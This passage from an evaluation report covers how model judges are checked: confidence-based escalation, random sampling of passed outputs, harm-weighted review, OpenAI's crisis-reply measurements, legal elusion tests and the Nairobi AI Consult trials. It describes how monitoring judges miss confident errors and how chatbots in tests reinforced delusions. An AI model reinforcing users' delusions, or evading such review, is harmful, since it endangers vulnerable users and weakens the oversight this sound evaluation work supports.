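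Escalation schemes for model judges usually route cases by the judge's confidence. The team accepts the verdicts with high confidence and sends the rest to a stronger judge or a person. But models' stated confidence tends to be too high, so verdicts given at 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, choose the cut-off with the help of human ratings. Their judges decide which of two answers is better, in three steps:

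1. **Measuring confidence.** The judge sees a few examples of one person's choices and then compares the new answers as that person might. It does this for up to five simulated annotators. Its confidence is the average probability they give to the answer they favour overall, so it falls when they disagree.
2. **Setting the cut-off.** The team takes about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict cut-off and lowers it gradually. At each step it counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from people's, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It stops before that limit exceeds the rate it will tolerate.
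3. **Escalating.** A comparison below the cut-off goes to a stronger judge, which has its own cut-off. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

The upper limit in the second step adds a safety margin. If the team tolerates 10% disagreement and 200 of the calibration comparisons pass a cut-off, the judge may differ from people on at most 14 of them, or 7%.

The result is a guarantee that

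P(judge agrees with people, given that it gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement. The guarantee itself holds with probability 1 − δ, because an unlucky calibration set can produce a cut-off that is too lax. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%. The proof assumes that the calibration comparisons are a random sample from the same source as the ones the judge will see later.

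With a target of 80% agreement with people, the system gave a verdict on 79.1% of Chatbot Arena comparisons and agreed with people on 81.7% of those. GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. Two much cheaper models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, gave 88% of the system's verdicts. With a target of 90%, the system gave a verdict on only 48.1% of comparisons.

The published system leaves the remaining comparisons undecided, but a team could send them to people. Out of 10,000 comparisons a day, reviewers would get about 2,100 with the 80% target and 5,200 with the 90% target. At $15 per review, that would cost about $31,000 or $78,000 a day.

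The undecided comparisons seem to be harder for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human ratings, an average of 81.5% of raters chose the more popular answer on these comparisons, compared with 90.2% on the ones the system had accepted. Disagreement may be harder to predict in medical cases, since the case labels in the HealthBench data explained very little of the disagreement among physicians.

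### Tests in 2026

The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer work also finds that strict targets leave people with a lot to read. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the results, which lowers the judge's confidence when its verdict depends on the order. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With up to 10% errors allowed, four open models accepted between 43% and 58% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual question first looks for evidence, and flags the case for human review only if it is still unsure.

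Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested routing with current models. JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation, judged every case first. When its confidence was below 90%, the case went to GPT-6 Astra. JEV costs about four cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 costs $12. JEV sent 31.5% of the 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. Together the two models were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of tasks, the system had to escalate 74% of comparisons to match GPT-6, and saved only a quarter of the cost.

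A cut-off that works on one mix of tasks can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, Li and colleagues chose a cut-off meant to keep the loss of accuracy to at most two percentage points. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult problems, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 comparisons used to choose the cut-off came from JudgeBench.

Style can also mislead a confident judge. When JEV's confidence was between 90% and 95%, it was wrong in 17% of comparisons where the worse answer was more elaborately written, and in 5% where the two answers had the same style. The results were worse when JEV and two other models looked for made-up facts in free-text answers without a reference to check against, as is the case for many chatbot answers to patients. The models agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, while their average confidence was above 90%. JEV's confidence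 was no better than chance at picking out its errors on this task, so no confidence cut-off would have helped.

A stronger model may not catch the first judge's confident mistakes even if those cases are escalated to it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested JEV and several language models on about 5,000 judgments with human labels, including some from HealthBench. The language models repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Escalating from JEV to these models saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. People might catch more of these errors, but they never see them when the pipeline escalates only low-confidence cases.

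### What an average guarantee allows

A guarantee about average agreement, like the replacement tests described earlier, can be worthless when failures are rare. If the failure rate is 5%, a judge that confidently passes everything meets a 90% agreement target, but it sends nothing to reviewers and misses every failure.

The team can instead set a limit on the share of failures among the outputs that the judge passes. For a limit of 0.5%, the rule of three requires reviewers to check about 600 passed outputs and find no failures. This guarantee is much more useful, but it still gives every failure the same weight, whether it is a wrong answer about hand cream or a wrong dose of chemotherapy.

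A judge's "agreement with people" can also be weaker evidence than it seems. On Chatbot Arena, it means agreement with one user's vote. Teams often pool several people's ratings of an output into a single label, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that this can make a judge appear to match or surpass people on cases where the raters disagreed. Teams should therefore also report the judge's results separately for outputs on which their reviewers agreed.

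The guarantee may not hold if the incoming cases change. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting cut-offs with answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The system still met its target in at least 90% of trials, though with the 90% target it gave a verdict on only 32% of comparisons, down from 48%. This is encouraging, but the questions and votes still came from the same website, whereas a hospital that opens its chatbot to children's parents changes the questions as well as the answers.

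Updating the scoring model has a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that got the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. This is an improvement, but a score of 10 no longer selects the same women, so a programme would need to recheck its cut-off.

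### Why the flagged cases can't give the failure rate

In the running example from the section on model judges, a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, and 500 of them are failures. The judge flags 875 outputs, including 400 of the failures, and passes 9,125, including the other 100 failures.

If people review only the flagged outputs, they find failures in 46% of them. If they assume everything else is fine, they get an overall failure rate of 4%. The true rate is 5%, but they can't learn that from the flagged outputs alone. The same problem appears in the Swedish data, where 7.2% of the women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with 0.6% of all the women in the AI group. Reading only the examinations with a score of 10 would have missed 36 of the 244 cancers.

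The error can grow without anyone noticing. If an update to the system adds 500 failures a day of a kind the judge doesn't recognise, the true failure rate doubles to 10%, but reviewers still find 400 failures among 875 flagged outputs.

A small random sample of the passed outputs fixes this. If people also read 300 of the 9,125, they will find about three failures, or 1.1%. Each sampled output stands for about 30, which gives an estimate of 100 missed failures and an overall failure rate of 5%. After the update, they would find about 20 failures in the sample and know that something had gone wrong.

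| What people review each day | Failures caught | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 875 flagged outputs | 400 | 4% or 46%, depending on the assumption |
| 1,175 random outputs | about 59 | 5%, ±1.2 points |
| 875 flagged outputs and 300 random passed ones | about 403 | 5%, ±1.1 points |

With the same number of reviews, the mixed plan catches nearly seven times as many failures as a purely random one and estimates the failure rate about as precisely. At $15 per review, the random part costs $4,500 a day and catches only about three failures, but it is the only part that can reveal the judge's confident mistakes.

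As with known-answer items, reviewers should see the random outputs mixed in with the flagged ones, so that the judge's verdict doesn't influence them.

The sample has to be larger when missed failures are very rare. Among the Swedish women with scores of 1 to 9, radiologists found about one cancer per 1,000 examinations, so a random sample of 300 examinations would contain none of them about three times in four.

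### Routing by uncertainty, by harm or by both

A team that routes only by confidence will spend much of its reviewers' time on uncertain cases that hardly matter. Li and colleagues note that if the costs of errors are known, the cut-off should depend on them. Let *q* be the judge's confidence, *H* the cost of a wrong verdict and *c* the cost of a human review. If the reviewer would always correct the error, a person should review the output when

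(1 − *q*) × *H* > *c*

At $15 per review, an output with 99% confidence is worth sending to a person if an error would cost more than $1,500. At 80% confidence, the figure is only $75. Here are four outputs with invented costs:

| Output | Chance the judge is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about hand cream | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| Advice about a sprained ankle | 5% | $1,000 | $50 |
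| Dose of a blood thinner | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Dose of chemotherapy | 0.01% | $500,000 | $50 |

If a reviewer has time for only one of these cases, routing by uncertainty sends them the hand cream, while routing by harm sends them the chemotherapy. Combining the two sends them the blood thinner, which is the best choice if the numbers are right. With enough reviewers, the combined rule would send them every case except the hand cream.

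The team would need about 30,000 reviews that found no errors to confirm an error rate as low as 0.01%, and the tests described above found many confident mistakes. If the judge were wrong about 1% of chemotherapy doses, the expected cost would be $5,000, and the team should have reviewed that output first.

It is therefore safer to have a person review all of the most dangerous outputs, whatever the judge's confidence. The team can use the combined rule for everything else, along with the random sample. But the list of dangerous outputs has to be short, because reviewing a third of 10,000 daily outputs at six minutes each would take 56 reviewers working six hours a day.

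## Finding rare failures: crisis conversations and legal document review

In the running example, 5% of outputs are failures, so a reviewer who reads at random finds about one in every 20. Dangerous conversations with a general-purpose chatbot are much rarer. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If ChatGPT handled 5% of those badly, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 random messages to find one bad reply. At two minutes per message and $150 an hour, that would cost about $200,000.

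Teams therefore use enriched sampling, in which a filter picks out conversations that probably contain the problem and experts read mostly those. This saves a lot of time, but the experts learn little about the failures that the filter misses. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence, and some courts have made them check what the software discards.

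### How OpenAI measured its replies

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. To measure the change, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing good and bad replies in three kinds of sensitive conversation, and estimated how often each kind of conversation occurs in real use.

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when events are this rare. OpenAI estimates that about 100 messages in a million show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the rest would flag about 1,090 messages, 92% of them false alarms. If a small change in the definitions raised the false-alarm rate to 0.11%, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 more messages, as many as there are real cases. OpenAI doesn't publish its detector's error rates, and it warns that its estimates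 may change materially.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the project by writing ideal replies, giving advice or rating replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated just over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
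| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Hard cases, rated by clinicians: fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Hard cases, rated by a model: undesired replies before and after the update | 73%, then 8% | 23%, then 9% | 50%, then 3% |
| Real use: estimated fall in undesired replies since August 2025 | 65% | 65% | 80% |

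OpenAI gives no margins of error for the clinicians' results. If half of the 677 replies came from each model and clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, the true fall in rejections could be from about 23% to 51%.

Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI doesn't report how many replies the clinicians rejected. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rejected half, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if they rejected 20%.

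Random errors by the clinicians would make the improvement look smaller than it was, as in any comparison of two systems. At 74% agreement, a true fall in bad replies from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 43% to 29%.

But disagreement about crisis replies may not be random. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies with a shared rubric. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third focused more on culture. The study included too few psychiatrists to show how common each view is, but it does show that a team could change its reported failure rate by hiring different experts.

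### Hard tests and real use

For two of the three kinds of conversation, the improvement is larger on the automated tests than in the real-use estimates. Undesired replies about psychosis and mania fell by 89% on the test but by an estimated 65% in real use, and for emotional reliance the figures were 94% and 80%. A likely reason is that OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, as described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A later model with different weaknesses would do better on such a test even if it failed just as often overall.

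OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average use. They can't be used to calculate the error rate in average use either, because nobody knows how many real conversations each test case represents.

The real-use figures don't include the starting rate of bad replies, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.5 million people a week. A failure rate of 3.5% would then affect about 52,000 people, and a rate of 0.35% about 5,000. OpenAI also doesn't explain who or what judged the replies in real use.

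### Disclosures and independent tests in 2026

OpenAI's later disclosures didn't include the missing rate. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company reported that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 40% or 10% of replies unsafe. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts, extends testing from emergencies to everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships.

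Outside groups have mostly had to write or simulate their own conversations. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT on 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and 79 neutral ones. Blinded clinicians rated all 474 replies. All three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to the psychotic prompts, as Psychiatric News reported in *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*. The researchers collected the replies in August 2025, so the study confirms that OpenAI had a problem but can't show whether the October update fixed it.

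Transluce, an independent research group, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of AI models. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours to look for, and automated judges scored the conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

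This supports OpenAI's claim of large improvements since GPT-4o, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A greatly improved model can still fail when testers deliberately look for failures. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

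Automated judges need checking against clinicians, and several groups have published such checks:

- *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) validated a suicide-risk test on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians from Spring Health, a mental-health company, rated each one without knowing which chatbot had taken part.
- Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, collected 488 ratings of single exchanges from 27 clinicians. The clinicians' scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with one another and 0.49 with the judge's.
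- Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, had six clinicians rate 151 simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4% of rubric items, but on only 65.7% of ratings of how severe the suicide risk was. The judge, GPT-4o, matched their consensus on 94.2% of items.

The K-Bench results suggest that narrow questions reduce disagreement. Clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on items about the chatbot's clinical judgment, and the judge matched their consensus on all 1,270 of them. But the 125 model configurations on the leaderboard averaged 99.8 out of 100 on those items. If the 151 conversations were similar, nearly every answer was a pass, so the perfect match is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. Scores for asking about the risk varied far more, from 22 to 93.

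Vowels and colleagues also compared their simulated patients with real users and found substantial overlap in language. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded people at risk, so the comparison doesn't show that the simulated patients talk like people in a crisis.

### An audit of real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which develops Ash. A model judge rated each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's safety classifier, a separate program that displays crisis resources, had caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal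 intent.

Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by the 800 flagged conversations to get a failure rate of 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Leaving those out raises the rate to 0.56%.

All three failures came from the first 10,000 conversations, when a conversation went to review if any of four runs flagged it. For the second 10,000, the researchers required three flags, which cut the number of flagged conversations from 576 to 224. Psychologists found no failures in this second batch, but the stricter rule may have kept some from being reviewed.

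Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that 0.38% is a lower bound, because psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. Even if they had read 500 of those at random and found no failures, the 19,200 could still have contained about 115 failures.

### Recall and the elusion test

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from documents lawyers have labelled and sorts the rest. The company has a reason not to search too thoroughly for damaging emails, much as an AI company has a reason not to search too thoroughly for its chatbot's failures.

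Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds. To estimate it, someone has to check the documents the search discarded, which lawyers call the null set. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the null set and count the relevant documents. The court in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* defines elusion as the fraction of discarded documents that are relevant.

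Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If two documents in 1,000 are relevant and the software discards everything, elusion is only 0.2%, but recall is zero.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

A detailed protocol comes from an antitrust case about chicken producers, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018). Once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it divides the collection into three piles and draws a random sample from each:

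- 500 documents that the review identified as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software excluded and nobody read

The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes all signs of where they came from. A lawyer who knows the case then labels them without seeing the earlier decisions. The set includes documents that human reviewers rejected, so it tests those reviewers as well as the software.

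Each pile's sample gives an estimate of the number of relevant documents in the whole pile. For an invented collection of a million documents, the calculation might look like this:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by a person | 50,000 | 25 of 500 | 2,500 |
| Excluded by software | 850,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 17,000 |

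Recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 2,500 + 17,000), or 82%. Only 2% of the unread documents are relevant (the elusion rate), but there are so many unread documents that this comes to 17,000. The uncertainty in the 17,000 figure alone means recall could be from about 78% to 86%.

Under the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The party must also give its opponent every relevant document in the sample that its search missed, unless the document is legally privileged. Both sides then discuss whether the missed documents are important or only repeat what the search had found. If they can't agree, a court-appointed expert called a special master decides whether the search must continue.

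That disclosure is a strong safeguard, and chatbot companies could adopt something similar. They could remove identifying details from a random sample of unflagged conversations, taken from users who had agreed to it, and let outside clinicians read them. A recall of 70% would be a poor target, though, because a missed email often duplicates one the lawyers already have, whereas each missed suicidal conversation may involve a different person.

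The same checks work when a generative model decides which documents are relevant. The Broiler Chicken order already covers manual review as well as software, and when no software is used, it calls for a sample of 2,500 documents that the human reviewers rejected. Documents that a generative model rejects and nobody reads would belong in the third pile. If lawyers change the model's instructions after seeing the results, they need a new sample, because the revised instructions may fix only the errors found in the old one.

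Validation costs far less than reading every document. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends two minutes on each document, labelling 3,000 documents costs $30,000. For a collection of a million documents, that is three cents per document, while reading the whole collection would cost $10 million.

### What 1,500 clean conversations prove

Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations. Clinicians read 500 of the flagged conversations and find failures in 100, so the flagged set contains about 2,000 failures. They also read 1,500 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 0.2% of the unflagged conversations, or 1,980, could still be failures, so the filter may have caught anywhere from about half of all failures to nearly all of them.

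The clinicians found 100 failures in 2,000 conversations, but the failure rate in real use is not 5%. They read one in 20 of the flagged conversations and one in 660 of the others, so each one counts for 20 or 660 in the estimate:

(100 × 20 + 0 × 660) / 1,000,000 = 0.2%

The unweighted figure is 25 times too high. The weighted estimate depends heavily on the unflagged sample. A single failure there would add 660 to the estimate, a third of what all 100 flagged failures add together.

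To show that the filter catches at least 90% of failures, clinicians would have to read about 13,400 unflagged conversations and find no failures. At $15 per review, this would cost about $200,000.

A second, looser filter can help clinicians find missed failures, but it doesn't make it much cheaper to establish an upper limit on how many there are. Suppose the filter picked out 90,000 borderline conversations, and clinicians read 1,000 of those and 500 of the remaining 900,000. If they found no failures among the 500, the 900,000 could still contain 5,400.

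### What the filter doesn't recognise

People in distress don't always use words that a safety classifier can detect. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

A blind spot in the filter also affects later measurements of improvement, because OpenAI uses the same guides to train its models and to track their performance. If half of all bad replies occur in conversations that the guides don't cover, a 65% fall in the other half could mean a fall of only about 33% overall. Having more clinicians rate the detected conversations wouldn't reveal the difference.

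Comparing two filters can give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds 2,000 real failures, another finds 1,000, and 800 appear on both lists. The first filter caught 80% of the second one's failures. If the filters work independently, the first also caught about 80% of all failures, so there are about 2,500 in total and both filters missed about 300. But two language models may miss the same coded or indirect messages, in which case the true total would be higher.

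The lawyers' protocol also can't detect relevant documents that were removed before sampling. The Broiler Chicken samples come from the collection left after keyword searches and other filters, and the order assumes that this collection is complete. If executives used a nickname for their price-fixing scheme and nobody searched for it, their emails could be missing from all three piles, and a recall of 82% wouldn't reflect them.

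Hospital records offer a check that doesn't depend on an AI company's filter, but they also have gaps. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental-health patients for words related to AI. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They write that this "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because one figure counts patients over more than three years and the other counts messages. The search also missed any patient whose clinician never asked about chatbots or didn't record the answer.

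## Checking ratings against patient outcomes: the Nairobi clinics

Most of the designs described so far treat expert ratings as correct. The mammography trial could check readers' judgments against cancers that appeared later, but few evaluations of language models follow patients. An exception is the evaluation of AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians about possible errors during a visit. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers evaluated it in 2025, first using physicians' ratings of medical records and then in a trial that followed patients for two weeks.

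Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the electronic record, the model checks each part and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal and must acknowledge a red one before continuing, but makes the final decision in both cases.

### What the physicians rated

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first evaluation. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

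A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw the patient's age, sex, vital signs and complaint, the clinician's note, any test results, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. They didn't know that the study was about an AI tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and ticked specific faults on a list. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

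Two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits, and one physician rated each of the others, for a total of 7,053 ratings. If each rating took ten minutes, the panel needed about 1,175 hours, which would cost about $176,000 at $150 an hour.

The main results cover the period starting in March, after Penda had fixed early technical problems and begun coaching clinicians to use the tool. The error rates below are calculated from the absolute and relative reductions in the paper.

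| What physicians rated | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative fall (95% interval) | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) | 0.22 |

Agreement among the panel's physicians was only fair, as it was in HealthBench, even though the panel had training calls, worked examples and regular office hours. Korom and colleagues also report that two physicians' scores were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time. Two people choosing scores at random would be that close 52% of the time.

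Low agreement among the physicians doesn't explain the results, because random mistakes shrink the measured difference between the groups, as with the ratings of ChatGPT's crisis replies. If about half of all treatments were wrong and physicians made mistakes equally often in both directions, a true difference of 15 percentage points would appear as only seven at a kappa of 0.22. Bias towards one group would be a bigger problem, and the physicians' reliance on written records could have caused it.

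### Better care or better notes

The tool changes what clinicians write. At the start of the study, the median note was about 500 characters in the group with the tool and 400 in the group without it. By the end, the medians were 600 and 490.

Longer notes could easily explain much of the decline in history errors, the largest of the four declines. Physicians were instructed to score how thoroughly the clinician had documented the history and examination, so it can count as an error when an officer listens to a child's chest but writes nothing down. If the tool prompts the officer to record the finding, the error disappears even though the child has received the same care.

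Treatment scores also depend on what the officer writes in the note. Giving an antibiotic that the documented findings don't justify gets the lowest score. If the officer adds that the tonsils had pus on them, the same prescription might be rated acceptable instead of an error. If fuller notes had this effect in seven of every 100 visits, they would account for the whole fall in treatment errors.

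*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) makes the general objection that reviewing records afterwards mainly tests whether they are internally consistent. Reviewers can't consider what the clinician missed or chose not to record.

That limitation can hide benefits too. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the warning, a reviewer might have noticed the heart rate in the record but could not have known about the abnormal sound.

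Korom and colleagues have some evidence that officers changed their decisions as well as their notes. The share of visits with inappropriate medicines fell from 59% to 52%, and the share with a main diagnosis that was probably wrong fell from 27% to 23%. In visits where the tool had raised a red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors fell by 32%, twice the overall reduction. In the paper's examples, officers deleted an unnecessary antibiotic or steroid after a warning. So at least some of the improvement was real, but we can't tell how much from the ratings.

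Using models as judges made the problem worse. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, the same rating instructions as the physicians. On treatment errors, the models agreed with the physicians more than the physicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.34 compared with 0.22. But the models' ratings showed the tool reducing treatment errors by 22% and 19%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and related models then graded those notes. A team that checked only agreement with physicians would have accepted these judges and overstated the benefit.

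### OpenAI's role and the safety reports

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. It also advised on the tool's development, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Of the paper's 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. Blinding protects the individual ratings from these interests, but it doesn't protect choices such as what to count as an error. The researchers published their analysis code, though not the patient data.

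Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about the others. Penda's team reviewed them and found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and the tool had generated red alerts for both. The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician couldn't see the alerts. The patient in the group with the tool was an infant with low oxygen, treated in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

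A company's own safety review can be much more favourable than another panel's. When Penda audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool, it found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when that version was in use. They found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the final record. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice about three times in 10,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The two groups of reviewers may have had different standards for harm, or the tool's advice may have changed between the reviews.

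### The trial

The second evaluation was *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from a warning would carry it into later visits without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

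The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A patient counted as a failure for any of these reasons:

- returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care
- a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, a life-threatening event or death

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event from a summary that didn't identify the group. If they couldn't agree after discussion, a third decided. The outcome still relies on expert judgment, but that judgment was based on what happened to the patient after the visit.

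Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group, but the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (13 fewer to one more). Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, but it is an adjusted estimate, and the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

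Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospitalisations and six deaths to the tool. By the rule of three, the tool could still cause a serious event in up to about one in 1,600 patients, even if the reviewers recognised every case. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, which made its funding more independent than the first study's. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, but it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

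### Do the two results conflict?

The trial also repeated the expert ratings, with the family physicians rating 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool, but the trial found no clear change in treatment failure. A different tool version or setting can't explain this difference between ratings and outcomes, because both came from the same tool, clinics and period.

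The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool instead reduced failures by 13%, the same proportion by which treatment errors fell in the first study, the trial had about a 12% chance of detecting the reduction, under its own assumptions about clustering. A trial with the usual 80% chance would need about 128,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

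The number is so large because few errors lead to treatment failure. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, but in the trial only 2% of patients seen without it had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would lead to one. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year across Penda. At one in 28, that would mean about 1,000 fewer treatment failures, or 2.5 per 1,000 visits, which is well within the range consistent with the trial's results.

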